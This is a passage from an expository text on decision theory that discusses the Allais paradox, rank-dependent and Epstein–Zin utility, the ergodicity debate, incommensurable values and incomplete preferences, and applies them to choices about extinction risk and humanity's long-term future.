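In the first choice, 82% took the safe option, and in the second, 83% took the riskier one. Setting the utility of receiving nothing at zero shows why nobody who maximises expected utility could make both choices.

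1. The first preference requires u($2,400) > 0.66u($2,400) + 0.33u($2,500).
2. Subtracting 0.66u($2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500).
3. The second preference requires 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400).

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so assuming that extra money matters less to richer people doesn't remove the contradiction. The table shows how the two preferences violate Independence. Within each choice, tickets 1 to 66 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so under Independence they should not affect the decision. The other 34 tickets have the same payoffs in both choices.

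The same pattern can arise when the outcomes are histories, with each dollar replaced by a good year for civilisation and a payoff of nothing replaced by immediate extinction. Someone might refuse a 1% chance of extinction when refusing guarantees 2,400 good years. If extinction is already likely, the same person might accept one more percentage point of risk for the chance of an extra century.

### How robust the pattern is

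*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched on 94% of the items, although the effects were somewhat weaker. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the Allais finding fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as $2,400 is to $2,500. In one laboratory experiment they discuss, which used small prizes, only 5% to 8% of people violated expected utility. Choices about the future of humanity resemble the conditions that favour the paradox, since the stakes are enormous and experimenters can only offer them hypothetically.

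Random error might explain part of the pattern. In Allais's own choices, described earlier, the second pair of options scales down the probabilities of the first, so the options in the second pair are closer in expected utility. People who all maximise expected utility but make errors of the same size in both choices will therefore split more evenly on the second. To address this, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, looked for cases where the majority switched sides, and found the Allais pattern in 41% of 143 studies and its reverse in 7%. Errors that only push choices towards an even split also cannot explain why 83% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the riskier option.

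Why people choose this way is less clear. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found that an aversion to receiving nothing explained their results better than an attraction to certainty. In the first choice only the risky option can leave a person with nothing, while in the second both can. Giving "nothing" a very low utility would not produce the pattern, because the choices contradict expected utility whatever utilities the outcomes have. People must be averse to the possibility itself. People with this attitude to extinction would pay a lot to rule it out, and much less to reduce the risk if they could not eliminate it.

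Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, proved that preferences which nearly satisfy the axioms can be represented by a function close to an expected utility function. Suppose a person values each lottery, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst that they would consider equally good. If the value of a mixture of two lotteries always differs by less than ε from the weighted average of their values, then some expected utility function matches the person's valuation of every lottery with n outcomes to within (n − 1)ε. When ε is 0.02, the error is below 0.02 for a lottery with two outcomes, but with 51 outcomes the bound covers the entire scale and so guarantees nothing. Lotteries over the future of humanity have far more outcomes than that, so the result is less reassuring for them than for laboratory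 gambles.

### Weighting the risks

One response is to change the formula. Expected utility can be computed by starting with the worst outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as, and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, passes those chances through a function r first. For three outcomes, from the worst x_1 to the best x_3, the value of a lottery is

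u(x_1) + r(P_2)[u(x_2) − u(x_1)] + r(P_3)[u(x_3) − u(x_2)],

where P_2 is the chance of getting at least x_2, and P_3 the chance of getting x_3. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, possible improvements count for less and the worst outcome for more.

Suppose Nora's utility is the number of dollars, and her r(p) is halfway between p and p². She values the risky option in the first choice at 0.985 × 2,400 + 0.219 × 100, or about $2,386, so she takes the safe $2,400. In the second choice she values a 33% chance of $2,500 at $548.60 and a 34% chance of $2,400 at $546.70, so she takes the riskier option. She makes both popular choices, and her preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity.

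Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used a function of this kind to describe behaviour, one that gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may also weight probabilities, and called the result risk-weighted expected utility. On her view, people can reasonably differ in how willing they are to risk a bad outcome for the chance of a good one, even if they agree about how good the outcomes are.

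This separates how much a person values an outcome from how much they dislike gambling, two attitudes that vNM utility combines. For the person who thought one more good century was as good as a 20% chance of a million good years, the century had a vNM utility of 0.2. If that person weights probabilities as Nora does, the century's utility is only r(0.2) = 0.12, and the other 0.08 comes from a dislike of gambling.

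### Can Nora be exploited?

Nora's preferences can cost her money when the draw takes place in stages. Suppose a first draw, this year, has a 66% chance of leaving her with nothing. If she gets through it, she will receive $2,400 in a later year. A dealer offers to take $1 today and replace that $2,400 with a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Nora accepts because she now has a 33% chance of $2,500 overall instead of a 34% chance of $2,400, which is worth about $1.90 more to her. If she gets through the first draw, however, she values the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 at about $2,391, so she pays the dealer another $5 to have the certain $2,400 back. Compared with refusing both trades, she loses $6 if she gets through the first draw and $1 if she doesn't.

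Like Ana when the lawyer offered to change her will, Nora could protect herself by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Suppose, however, that she can choose between the cash and the gamble after the first draw. She would like to choose the gamble when the time comes, but predicts that she will choose the cash. She would therefore pay $1 today to commit herself to the gamble, although she could choose it later for free.

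Defenders of preferences like Nora's reply that she should make a plan and stick to it. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. If she decides on the gamble before the first draw and takes it when the time comes, no dealer can profit from her. But she will have to turn down $2,400 that she prefers to the gamble at that moment, because of a plan she made when she could still have lost in the first draw. Critics ask why a danger that has passed should affect what she does now.

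The economist Mark Machina thought that such dangers can matter. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells his example of a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it directly to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. Suppose the coin favours Abbie, and Ben points out that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat. She can reasonably refuse to toss again, because Ben has had his chance. Anyone who insists that she must ignore the first toss is assuming something close to Independence, so the money pump will not persuade people who reject Independence for this reason.

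Ben's lost chance matters because the mother cares about fairness, but it is harder to see why tickets that nobody drew should matter to Nora. Resolute choice is also more difficult over centuries, because the people who make a plan will not be there to carry it out. A government could follow Nora's rule and decide that, if civilisation survives the next hundred years, its successors should take a particular gamble. Those successors may prefer the safe option when they apply the same rule from their own situation, and they never agreed to the plan.

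### Learning the result early

Suppose Iris, who is 30, has a 50% chance of carrying a gene that causes a fatal disease at about 60. She could take a test now to find out. If the only outcomes are "falls ill at 60" and "stays healthy", taking the test and waiting both give her a 50% chance of each. Expected utility theory treats options with the same final probabilities as the same lottery, so Iris must be indifferent between finding out now and finding out in thirty years.

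Few people would be. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory that allows for such preferences. They replaced ordinary lotteries with trees that record what happens in each period and when each uncertainty is resolved. Independence still applies to lotteries resolved on the same date, but two trees with the same final probabilities can differ in value. The utility of a situation at time t has the form

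U_t = W(c_t, E[U_{t+1}]),

where c_t is what the person gets in that period, E[U_{t+1}] is the expected utility of the situation they will face next, and W is a rule for combining the two.

The shape of W determines whether a person wants to know early. Suppose a fair coin toss leads to either a good future with utility 10 or a bad one with utility 4, and that W, with the present held fixed, squares the expected utility of the future. If the toss comes later, the value today is 7², or 49. If it comes first, the value is the average of 10² and 4², which is 58, so the person wants an early toss. If W takes the square root, they prefer to wait. If W multiplies by a constant, they don't care when the toss happens.

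The most widely used version comes from a 1989 paper by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. It assumes that each period's outcome is an amount of consumption:

U_t^ρ = (1 − β)c_t^ρ + β(E[U_{t+1}^α])^{ρ/α}.

The formula first replaces the uncertain future with the certain level of utility that would be just as good, using α, which controls aversion to risk. It then combines that level with today's consumption using ρ, which controls how much the person minds uneven consumption over time. The remaining parameter, β, measures patience.

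In the usual discounted utility model, α and ρ are equal, so one number has to represent both attitudes. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, points out that people can dislike risk because it makes consumption uneven, and may also dislike uncertainty itself. The usual model includes only the first reason. For example, a single coin toss could make every coming century good or every one bad, or a separate toss could decide each century. Discounted utility treats these as equally good, because each century has a 50% chance of being good either way. Many people would find the single toss much more frightening.

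The four axioms do not require anyone to treat them as equal. A person can add up the utilities of the centuries, apply a function that flattens out as the total rises, and maximise the expected result. They will then prefer the separate tosses, while still being indifferent to when they learn the results. Traeger showed that if such a person's attitude to risk also stays the same as time passes, they cannot discount future utility merely because it comes later. Discounting would make a distant gamble's stakes smaller now than when its date arrives, so the person would fear the gamble less now. The proof assumes a finite planning horizon. People can still give less weight to the distant future because they are less certain about it.

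### The price of knowing

Under the Epstein–Zin formula, a person prefers early resolution whenever 1 − α is greater than 1 − ρ, which means that they are more averse to risk than to unevenness. Financial economists usually assume this, because it helps to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) worked out what this assumption implies for a person whose consumption will grow unpredictably for ever, and who can learn its entire course next month. The knowledge would be useless for planning, because the consumption is already fixed. They calculated the largest share of present and future consumption that the person would give up to find out.

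With the settings of a leading model, the person would give up 23% to 31% just to know the result in advance, and about twice as much, 48% to 57%, to remove the risk altogether. The share given up for advance knowledge was 42% in a model where the risk of economic disaster varies and stays high for long periods, and 22% without that persistence. In a model with no disasters, where each period's growth was independent of the last, it was never above 9.5%.

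Epstein and colleagues considered the higher figures implausible, though they knew of no experiment that measured how much people would give up. The figures are therefore a problem for these settings rather than evidence about what people want. The problem gets worse over long horizons. In one simple case, which the paper solves exactly, a person who discounts the future at about 2.4% a year would give up 27% to learn how it will turn out. A more patient person, who discounts it at 0.24% a year, would give up 97%.

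People might pay for early knowledge because it could help with plans that the model leaves out, as Kreps and Porteus suggested. It could also relieve anxiety, although Epstein and colleagues argue that anxiety does not fit the formula, because an anxious person's willingness to bear a given risk would change as its date approached. Traeger argues that a rational person would pay nothing for information they cannot use.

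### Putting the worry into the outcome

Defenders of the original theory can say that planning and anxiety belong in the description of the outcome. If Iris learns at 30 that she will stay healthy, she might start a long training course and sleep well for thirty years. If she waits, she might spend those years worrying and reach 60 in the same good health. These are different outcomes with different utilities, so taking the test and waiting are different lotteries, and Iris can prefer either without violating an axiom.

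The same approach can explain the Allais choices. Someone who draws ticket 100 after turning down a certain $2,400 gets nothing and may also regret the decision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) develops a formal theory in which utility can depend on what would have happened under the other option. The popular choices violate Independence if the outcomes are only the prizes, but not if they also include what would have happened otherwise. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a case that regret cannot explain, in which the draw happens after your death and the money goes to your children, who never learn about it. You might still prefer the safe option. The textbook's answer is to count having taken an avoidable risk as part of the outcome.

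As with the man choosing between Rome and the mountains, the danger is that no behaviour would then count as a violation. The textbook accepts this and compares expected utility theory to other scientific theories that can be tested only together with further assumptions. We often know a lot about what people care about. For instance, if Iris wants the test because waiting makes her anxious, she should want it less when the wait is a week than when the wait is thirty years.

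More seriously, the richer descriptions interfere with constructing a utility function. To find Iris's utilities, we need her preferences among lotteries over all the outcomes, which now include "has known since 30 that she will stay healthy" and "has known since 30 that she will fall ill". A lottery that decides between these two when she is 60 is impossible, because she would have to know the result thirty years before the draw. Completeness still requires her to rank it against every other lottery. The textbook concludes that, if people can care about anything, either Completeness or most of the other axioms become very implausible. Saving Independence in this way therefore weakens the argument that people have a vNM utility function.

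### Gambles that repeat

Suppose a fair coin multiplies your wealth by 1.5 if it lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average factor is 1.05, so each toss adds 5% to your expected wealth. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. A long series has about as many heads as tails, so your wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per toss (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

In *Function-Coherent Gambles*, Wheeler asks whether you should stake one euro on 30 such tosses. The average result is €4.32, but with 15 heads and 15 tails you would end up with 21 cents, and your chance of making any profit is about 29%. After 1,000 tosses, that chance falls to about one in 7,000. The average keeps growing because a few very lucky sequences produce huge winnings.

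The physicist Ole Peters argued in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that such cases undermine expected utility theory. A process is ergodic if the average over all its possible outcomes equals the average that one person experiences over time. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic. Peters claimed that economists had assumed ergodicity without noticing, and objected that he does not "harvest the average psychological consequences of the actions of [his] multiverse clones". He thought people should instead judge a gamble by how fast their wealth will grow over time, and so refuse the coin game.

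Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, replied that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity or about any process over time. It ranks probability distributions over final outcomes, so it applies even to a decision that one person makes once, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average outcome. To apply it to the coin game, you work out the probability of each amount you might end up with, then average the utilities of those amounts, weighted by their probabilities.

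Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives the same result as Peters. The average change in utility per toss is ½ln 1.5 + ½ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so you should refuse both one toss and thirty. Staking all your wealth on each of thirty tosses is as bad as losing 79% of it for certain. If you can choose how much to stake, you maximize the same expected utility by betting a quarter of your wealth each time. Your wealth is then multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically grows by about 0.6% per toss. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to their wealth, or nearly so, should keep staking everything. That could make sense for one of thousands of charities that toss separate coins and share the proceeds, and Peters accepts the use of averages when people pool their winnings.

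Peters acknowledges that the equations of the two approaches can be very similar, but he thinks the growth rate explains what economists attribute to psychology. Doctor and colleagues respond with an example in which you have $10,000 and face three rounds. Under process A, each round divides your wealth by 1,000, which leaves you with a tiny fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies your wealth by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it shrinks by a factor of 10^200,000. B makes you a multimillionaire with a probability above 99.9%, but A has the higher average growth rate. Almost everyone would choose B. Logarithmic utility also favours A, so the example is an equal problem for it. But expected utility theory allows other utility functions, including ones that treat all tiny sums as about equally bad, whereas a rule of maximising growth can't be adjusted in this way.

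Peters also cited an experiment by Meder and colleagues, in which people chose between 50–50 gambles over 312 rounds. The gambles added or subtracted money in one version and multiplied it in the other. The researchers inferred a different utility function from each, as Peters would predict. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each round as a separate decision with its own payout, but the experimenters picked ten rounds at random at the end and paid only the final total. The effect of multiplying is also harder to work out, so people may have been more cautious simply because they were less sure of the odds.

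The dispute weakens one popular argument for expected utility, that maximising it gives the best results in the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who puts everything she has into ten start-ups in succession, each with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. Each investment doubles her money on average, but her chance of avoiding ruin is about one in ten million. The law of large numbers does not help people whose losses stop them from playing again. Extinction is the extreme case, since humanity gets no second attempt. The argument from the four axioms does not rely on repetition, but it does require us to evaluate a whole policy at once. A civilisation that accepts a 1% risk of extinction every century has only a 37% chance of surviving for a hundred centuries, so evaluating its policy means weighing that 37% against whatever it gains by taking the risks.

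## Can every pair of possible futures be ranked?

To decide whether a gain is worth some risk of extinction, a person has to compare very different futures. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two futures, they either prefer one or are indifferent between them.

Suppose Hanna compares two futures, each lasting a million years. In the Garden, ten million people at a time live peacefully on Earth, devote themselves to music, poetry and craft, and leave the rest of the universe alone. In the Voyage, trillions of people spread across the galaxy, discover most of what there is to know about nature, and live good but restless lives. Hanna has thought hard about both and prefers neither, so if her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between them.

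### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that she isn't. Let Garden+ be the Garden with one more good year at the end.

1. Hanna prefers neither the Garden nor the Voyage to the other.
2. She prefers Garden+ to the Garden, because a good year is worth having.
3. She doesn't prefer Garden+ to the Voyage. If a million years of art did not settle the matter, one more year won't.
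4. If she were indifferent between the Garden and the Voyage, then by Transitivity she would prefer Garden+ to the Voyage, which she doesn't.
5. So she is not indifferent. She has no preference either, so her preferences violate Completeness.

If Hanna were instead indifferent between the Garden and the Voyage, and between the Voyage and Garden+, her preference for Garden+ over the Garden would violate Transitivity. She would therefore still have no vNM utility function.

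According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Later philosophers used it to argue about which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers. Joseph Raz's example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career still wouldn't seem better than the musical one.

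Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a general version of the argument that does not depend on a verdict about any particular pair. We can apply it to futures by varying the length of the Garden. A Garden that lasts a week is worse than the Voyage, and we suppose that one lasting a billion years is better. Chang's premise is that a tiny change cannot take an option from worse to better than something so different. If adding one year can't do this, then at some length in between, the Garden is neither better nor worse than the Voyage. The two can't be equally good at that length, because then adding half a year would make the Garden better and removing half a year would make it worse, so a one-year difference would take it from worse to better, which the premise rules out.

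Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle about baldness. Adding a single hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, yet a man with a full head of hair is not bald. Chang denies that her argument relies on the same trick, but the resemblance is one reason some philosophers think it shows only that "better" is vague.

### Why neither future seems better

Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. For him, the mark of incommensurability is that one option can be slightly improved without becoming better than the other. On his view, nothing is missing from Hanna's understanding. She has good reasons to choose the Garden and good reasons to choose the Voyage, and either choice would be rational.

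Most philosophers assume that if two things can be compared, one must be better or they must be equally good. Chang proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", which she thinks Raz overlooked. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity, she imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. If a small difference in one respect can't make comparison impossible, Mozart can be compared with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be related in some other way. In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson questions the assumption about small differences because it may take for granted what Chang needs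 to prove.

Even if Chang is right about parity, Completeness still fails. The axiom allows only preference and indifference, and a utility function can only give the Garden a number higher than, lower than or equal to the other future's. Chang concludes that standard utility functions may be unable to model rational preferences.

John Broome's explanation is vagueness. Suppose the Garden is definitely worse than the Voyage if it lasts less than 200,000 years and definitely better if it lasts more than five million. Between those lengths, we could make "better" precise in many ways. One way puts the switch at one million years and another at three million, and nothing about the meaning of the word or the futures themselves makes either correct. A two-million-year Garden is better than the Voyage on the first version and worse on the second, so the claim that it is better is neither true nor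 false. But on every precise version, it is better, worse or equally good. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish this situation from genuine incomparability.

Broome used to think he could rule out incommensurability with his collapsing principle. It says that if A is definitely not better than B, but it is unclear whether B is better than A, then B is definitely better. Suppose that Gardens lasting between half a million and three million years are incommensurable with the Voyage, and that this range has blurred boundaries. The Voyage is definitely not better than a Garden on the upper boundary, but it is unclear whether that Garden is better than the Voyage. By the principle, the Garden is definitely better, so it isn't on a blurred boundary. A range of incommensurable lengths would therefore need boundaries exact to the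 year, which is hard to believe.

In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome concedes that the principle has exceptions. Luke Elson found one in his own taste in holidays. He prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

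Broome now relies more on the idea that a longer Garden should have a stronger claim against the Voyage, even when the comparison is unsettled. Vagueness can explain this, because a longer Garden is better than the Voyage under more of the precise meanings of "better". If the two are incommensurable in Raz's sense, every Garden in the unsettled range seems to stand in exactly the same relation to the Voyage. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, since believers in incommensurability might explain the gradation another way. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and describes a model that includes both.

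### Perhaps we just don't know

On the remaining view, one future is better than the other, or they are exactly equal, but we don't know which. This avoids adding a new relation to the theory of value. It also needs only one exact point at which the Garden switches from worse to better, while a range of incommensurable options has a boundary at each end. But it implies that some precise length of the Garden, down to the second, is as good as the Voyage, though we may never be able to discover that length.

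Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, you may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Chang grants that people have no such authority in most important cases, so she adds the example of a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. After months of reading and discussion, the committee judges that neither candidate's work shows more talent. Its members think they have positive evidence for this judgment and don't feel uncertain about it. Anyone who says they are mistaken has to explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

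These replies are weakest for the distant future. Nobody has sampled both the Garden and the Voyage, or studied them as closely as a committee studies two job candidates. Hanna's judgement that neither is better could easily come from a failure of imagination.

A different argument for complete rankings comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that comparatives all follow the same logic, whether they are about height, beauty or goodness. On their view, if two things can both be assessed for beauty, then either one is more beautiful or they are equally beautiful. They think apparent exceptions involve a change of meaning, as when someone asks whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue. They also rely on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. This implies that if two futures can't be ranked against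 each other, either both are good or neither is. Carlson and Risberg (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the arguments that rest on this principle.

Even if one future must be better, Hanna might have no preference, because she doesn't know which one. She could treat her uncertainty as a gamble with, say, a 60% chance that the Voyage is better. But to calculate an expected utility, she would also have to say how much better it would be in that case, and how much worse otherwise. If her doubt is between a theory that values art most and one that values discovery most, she needs a common scale for the two theories, which raises the same difficulty as adding Ruth's utilities to Sam's.

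Hanna can also have a complete ranking when the value of the options does not determine one. Rabinowicz analyses parity as a case in which it is rational to prefer either option. Someone who loves exploration could then prefer the Voyage, and someone who loves music the Garden, without either of them making a mistake. On this account, completeness would be rationally permissible but not required.

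### Aumann's objection

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that a person can always decide between any two alternatives. The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that, like some of the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but unlike them it is also hard to accept as an ideal.

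Aumann pointed out that some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and may feel unable to reach an honest decision, while others are too complex for intuition. A person might also be able to make only rough comparisons. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which they would switch. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases. Constructing a utility function requires one, because each outcome's utility is calculated from the exact odds at which the person would switch.

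Choices about humanity's future fit all three of Aumann's descriptions. Hanna will never have to choose between the Garden and the Voyage, she cannot comprehend a million years of either, and if she named the length at which she would switch, she would be making the number up.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes Completeness from axioms such as Transitivity and Independence, which are requirements of coherence and restrict how a person's preferences fit together. Completeness requires the person to have the preferences in the first place. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has conflicting preferences, but someone with no view about how X and Y compare has no preference between them that could conflict with others.

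The natural defence of Completeness is that people have to act, but a choice need not reveal a preference. A government that can afford only one of two programmes will fund one or neither, and an observer could record its choice as a preference. Yet an official who picks a programme by tossing a coin need not prefer it, and a slightly better version of the other programme might not have changed the decision. The economist Amartya Sen separated two standards for a justified choice. The first requires an option at least as good as every alternative, which Hanna may not have. The second requires only that no available alternative is better, and by that standard she can choose either future.

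### Why distance might widen the gaps

Almost everyone can rank a million good years above extinction, or above 999,999 otherwise identical years, so length alone doesn't make futures hard to rank. The difficulty comes from differences in kind, and there are several reasons to expect it more often when histories are long.

People usually settle hard comparisons by trying the options. A person who can't choose between two cities can spend a month in each, but nobody can try the Garden and the Voyage that way. Some of the resulting hesitation is ignorance about the two futures. But preferences often form through experience, so a person who has never lived in anything like either future may have no preference to discover.

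Values also change. If Hanna expected to live for a thousand years, she might love exploration in her first century and music in her seventh. She could have a complete ranking at each age and still have no ranking of whole lives, unless she decides which age's values should count. Over many generations, the inhabitants of the Voyage may come to value things that nobody cares about today, and we would have to decide whether to judge their civilisation by our standards or theirs.

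The two futures would also contain different people. In most policy choices, we can ask who gains, who loses and by how much. But none of the people born a thousand years into the Garden would exist in the Voyage, so they wouldn't be worse off in it. Comparing the futures therefore requires more abstract judgements about how to trade off the number of lives, their quality and a civilisation's achievements.

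Parfit used gaps of this kind to resist a conclusion he found repugnant. The argument for that conclusion starts with ten billion people who all have excellent lives. Each step lowers everyone's quality of life slightly and increases the population enormously, until everyone's life is barely worth living. If every step is an improvement, Transitivity implies that this last, vast population is better than the original ten billion. Parfit answered that at some step the two populations are only imprecisely equal, so the larger one is not better and the argument fails. This is easier to believe than the claim that the larger population is worse.

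However, the gap stops the chain only if no number of extra people could make the larger population better. Hanna's gap does not meet this condition, because she would choose a long enough Garden over the Voyage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chang, who offers a similar solution based on parity, admits that such a persistent gap is generally implausible. Two careers may be on a par, but a big enough pay rise would make one of them better. A gap that no number of extra people could close is similar to lexical priority, except that lexical priority would rank the smaller population higher instead of leaving the two unranked.

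### Not knowing what will happen

Hanna knows exactly what each future contains. In practice, people have to choose between actions, often with little idea which future an action will bring about. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It concerns belief rather than preference, and someone can have it without having Hanna's problem, or the reverse. A perfect forecast would end cluelessness, but Hanna would still be unable to rank the futures.

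*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be entirely ignorant of whether the distant future will be good or bad overall. Part of its evidence is psychologist Philip Tetlock's twenty years of research on political and economic forecasts, in which experts' accuracy fell towards chance within five years. According to the paper, if we have no evidence either way, we should consider good and bad futures equally likely, which makes the expected value of the distant future zero.

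This has a large effect on priorities. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumed that future people will on average have good lives, and one of their lower estimates is that there will be 100 trillion of them. On those figures, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. If the distant future instead has an expected value of zero, only the people who would die in the catastrophe count, and with eight billion people alive, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

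A person who reasons in this way satisfies Completeness, because they have a utility and a probability for every outcome and so can rank any two actions. But the step from having no evidence to assigning equal probabilities is doubtful, as a version of the small-improvement test shows. If Hanna thought that good and bad futures were equally likely, even the slightest evidence of moral progress should make her think a good one more likely. If it doesn't, she has no definite probability for a good future, and may be unable to rank two actions even when she can rank all their possible outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory doesn't cover this case, because it takes the probabilities as given.

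### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

It is hard to test whether people have incomplete preferences, because an experiment that forces a choice will always produce one. The telephone surveys by Cropper and colleagues, for example, could not distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options. The median respondent treated six lives saved in 25 years as equal to one saved today. A respondent who was truly indifferent between saving 100 people now and 600 later would switch to the later programme if it saved one more person. A respondent who could not rank the two might not switch until the later programme saved 1,000.

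One way to test whether people can rank two options is to let them postpone the choice for a small fee. Someone who prefers one option can take it at once, and someone who is indifferent can take either, so neither has a reason to pay. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this design with lotteries in *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), and concluded from the postponements that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. But a person might also pay for time because they expect to learn something or think their tastes may change.

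Another approach is to look for people who deliberately vary their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told people that they would face the same questions about lotteries several times in a row. A large majority gave different answers to the same question, mainly when neither lottery was clearly better. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because the repetitions came one after another. Some participants paid to have a coin toss decide, which an indifferent person would have no reason to do.

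Deliberate randomising doesn't prove that someone's preferences are incomplete. A mother may prefer tossing a coin for a treat to giving it outright to either of her children. Her preferences can be complete, but they violate Independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. People who randomise between lotteries may also prefer the randomisation itself, or they may be avoiding responsibility for a choice they can't justify.

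The outcomes in these experiments were small sums of money, which are familiar and easy to rank. If gaps appear even there, they come from the difficulty of comparing risks, and comparing civilisations should be harder still. But people have little reason to think carefully about a few dollars, and some of their gaps might close if the stakes were higher. More thought may not help with distant futures, and waiting is less useful because no one will live to see how they turn out. The experiments therefore make gaps in preferences about the far future more plausible, but they don't show how common those gaps are or whether they would survive the kind of reflection Hanna has given to her two civilisations.

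## Can preferences with gaps be represented, and can they be exploited?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected that a theory without Completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never worked it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so by giving a person a set of utility functions, U, instead of a single one. The person weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y on every function in the set:

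X ≽ Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U.

Economists call this a multi-utility representation. When X scores higher on one function and Y on another, the person has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either.

Suppose Vera has two utility functions over the earlier histories A (a million flourishing years), B (one more good century and then the end) and C (the end now). Both assign 1 to A and 0 to C, but one assigns 0.1 to B and the other assigns it 0.4. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected utility of p under both functions.

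- If p is 40% or more, Vera prefers the gamble to B.
- If p is 10% or less, she prefers B.
- If p is in between, she has no preference. A 25% chance of A beats B on the first function (0.25 against 0.1) and loses on the second (0.25 against 0.4).

Raising the chance from 25% to 26% makes the gamble better, but Vera still can't rank it against B. The same pattern appeared in the small-improvement argument, where Hanna compared the Garden with the Voyage.

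### What the theorem requires

Dubra and colleagues proved that a person has such a set of utility functions if their preferences satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a continuity condition, and the possible outcomes form a compact set. Any finite list of histories is compact, but a collection of ever longer futures with no upper limit is not, at least if we measure the distance between two futures by their difference in length.

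In the 2002 working version of the paper, the continuity condition says that if a person weakly prefers each lottery in one series to its counterpart in another, and both series converge to a limit, the person must weakly prefer the first limit to the second. Vera prefers the gamble to B at 41%, 40.1%, 40.01% and so on, so she must weakly prefer it at 40%, and she does. This condition replaces the Continuity axiom, which Vera violates because no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

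The theorem works because, under Independence, a person's attitude to swapping one lottery for another depends only on how the probabilities change. Swapping B for the 40% gamble moves 100 percentage points from B, 40 to A and 60 to C. Swapping the 10% gamble for B moves 10 points from A and 90 from C to B. Vera welcomes both changes, so she also welcomes their sum, which moves 30 points from C to A. All the changes she welcomes are combinations of these two, and they form a cone, a set that contains every sum and positive multiple of its members. A utility function fits her preferences if it gives none of these changes a negative value. The continuity condition ensures that the cone includes its boundary, so at least one fitting function gives a negative value to any change outside it. She therefore welcomes a change exactly when no fitting function gives it a negative value.

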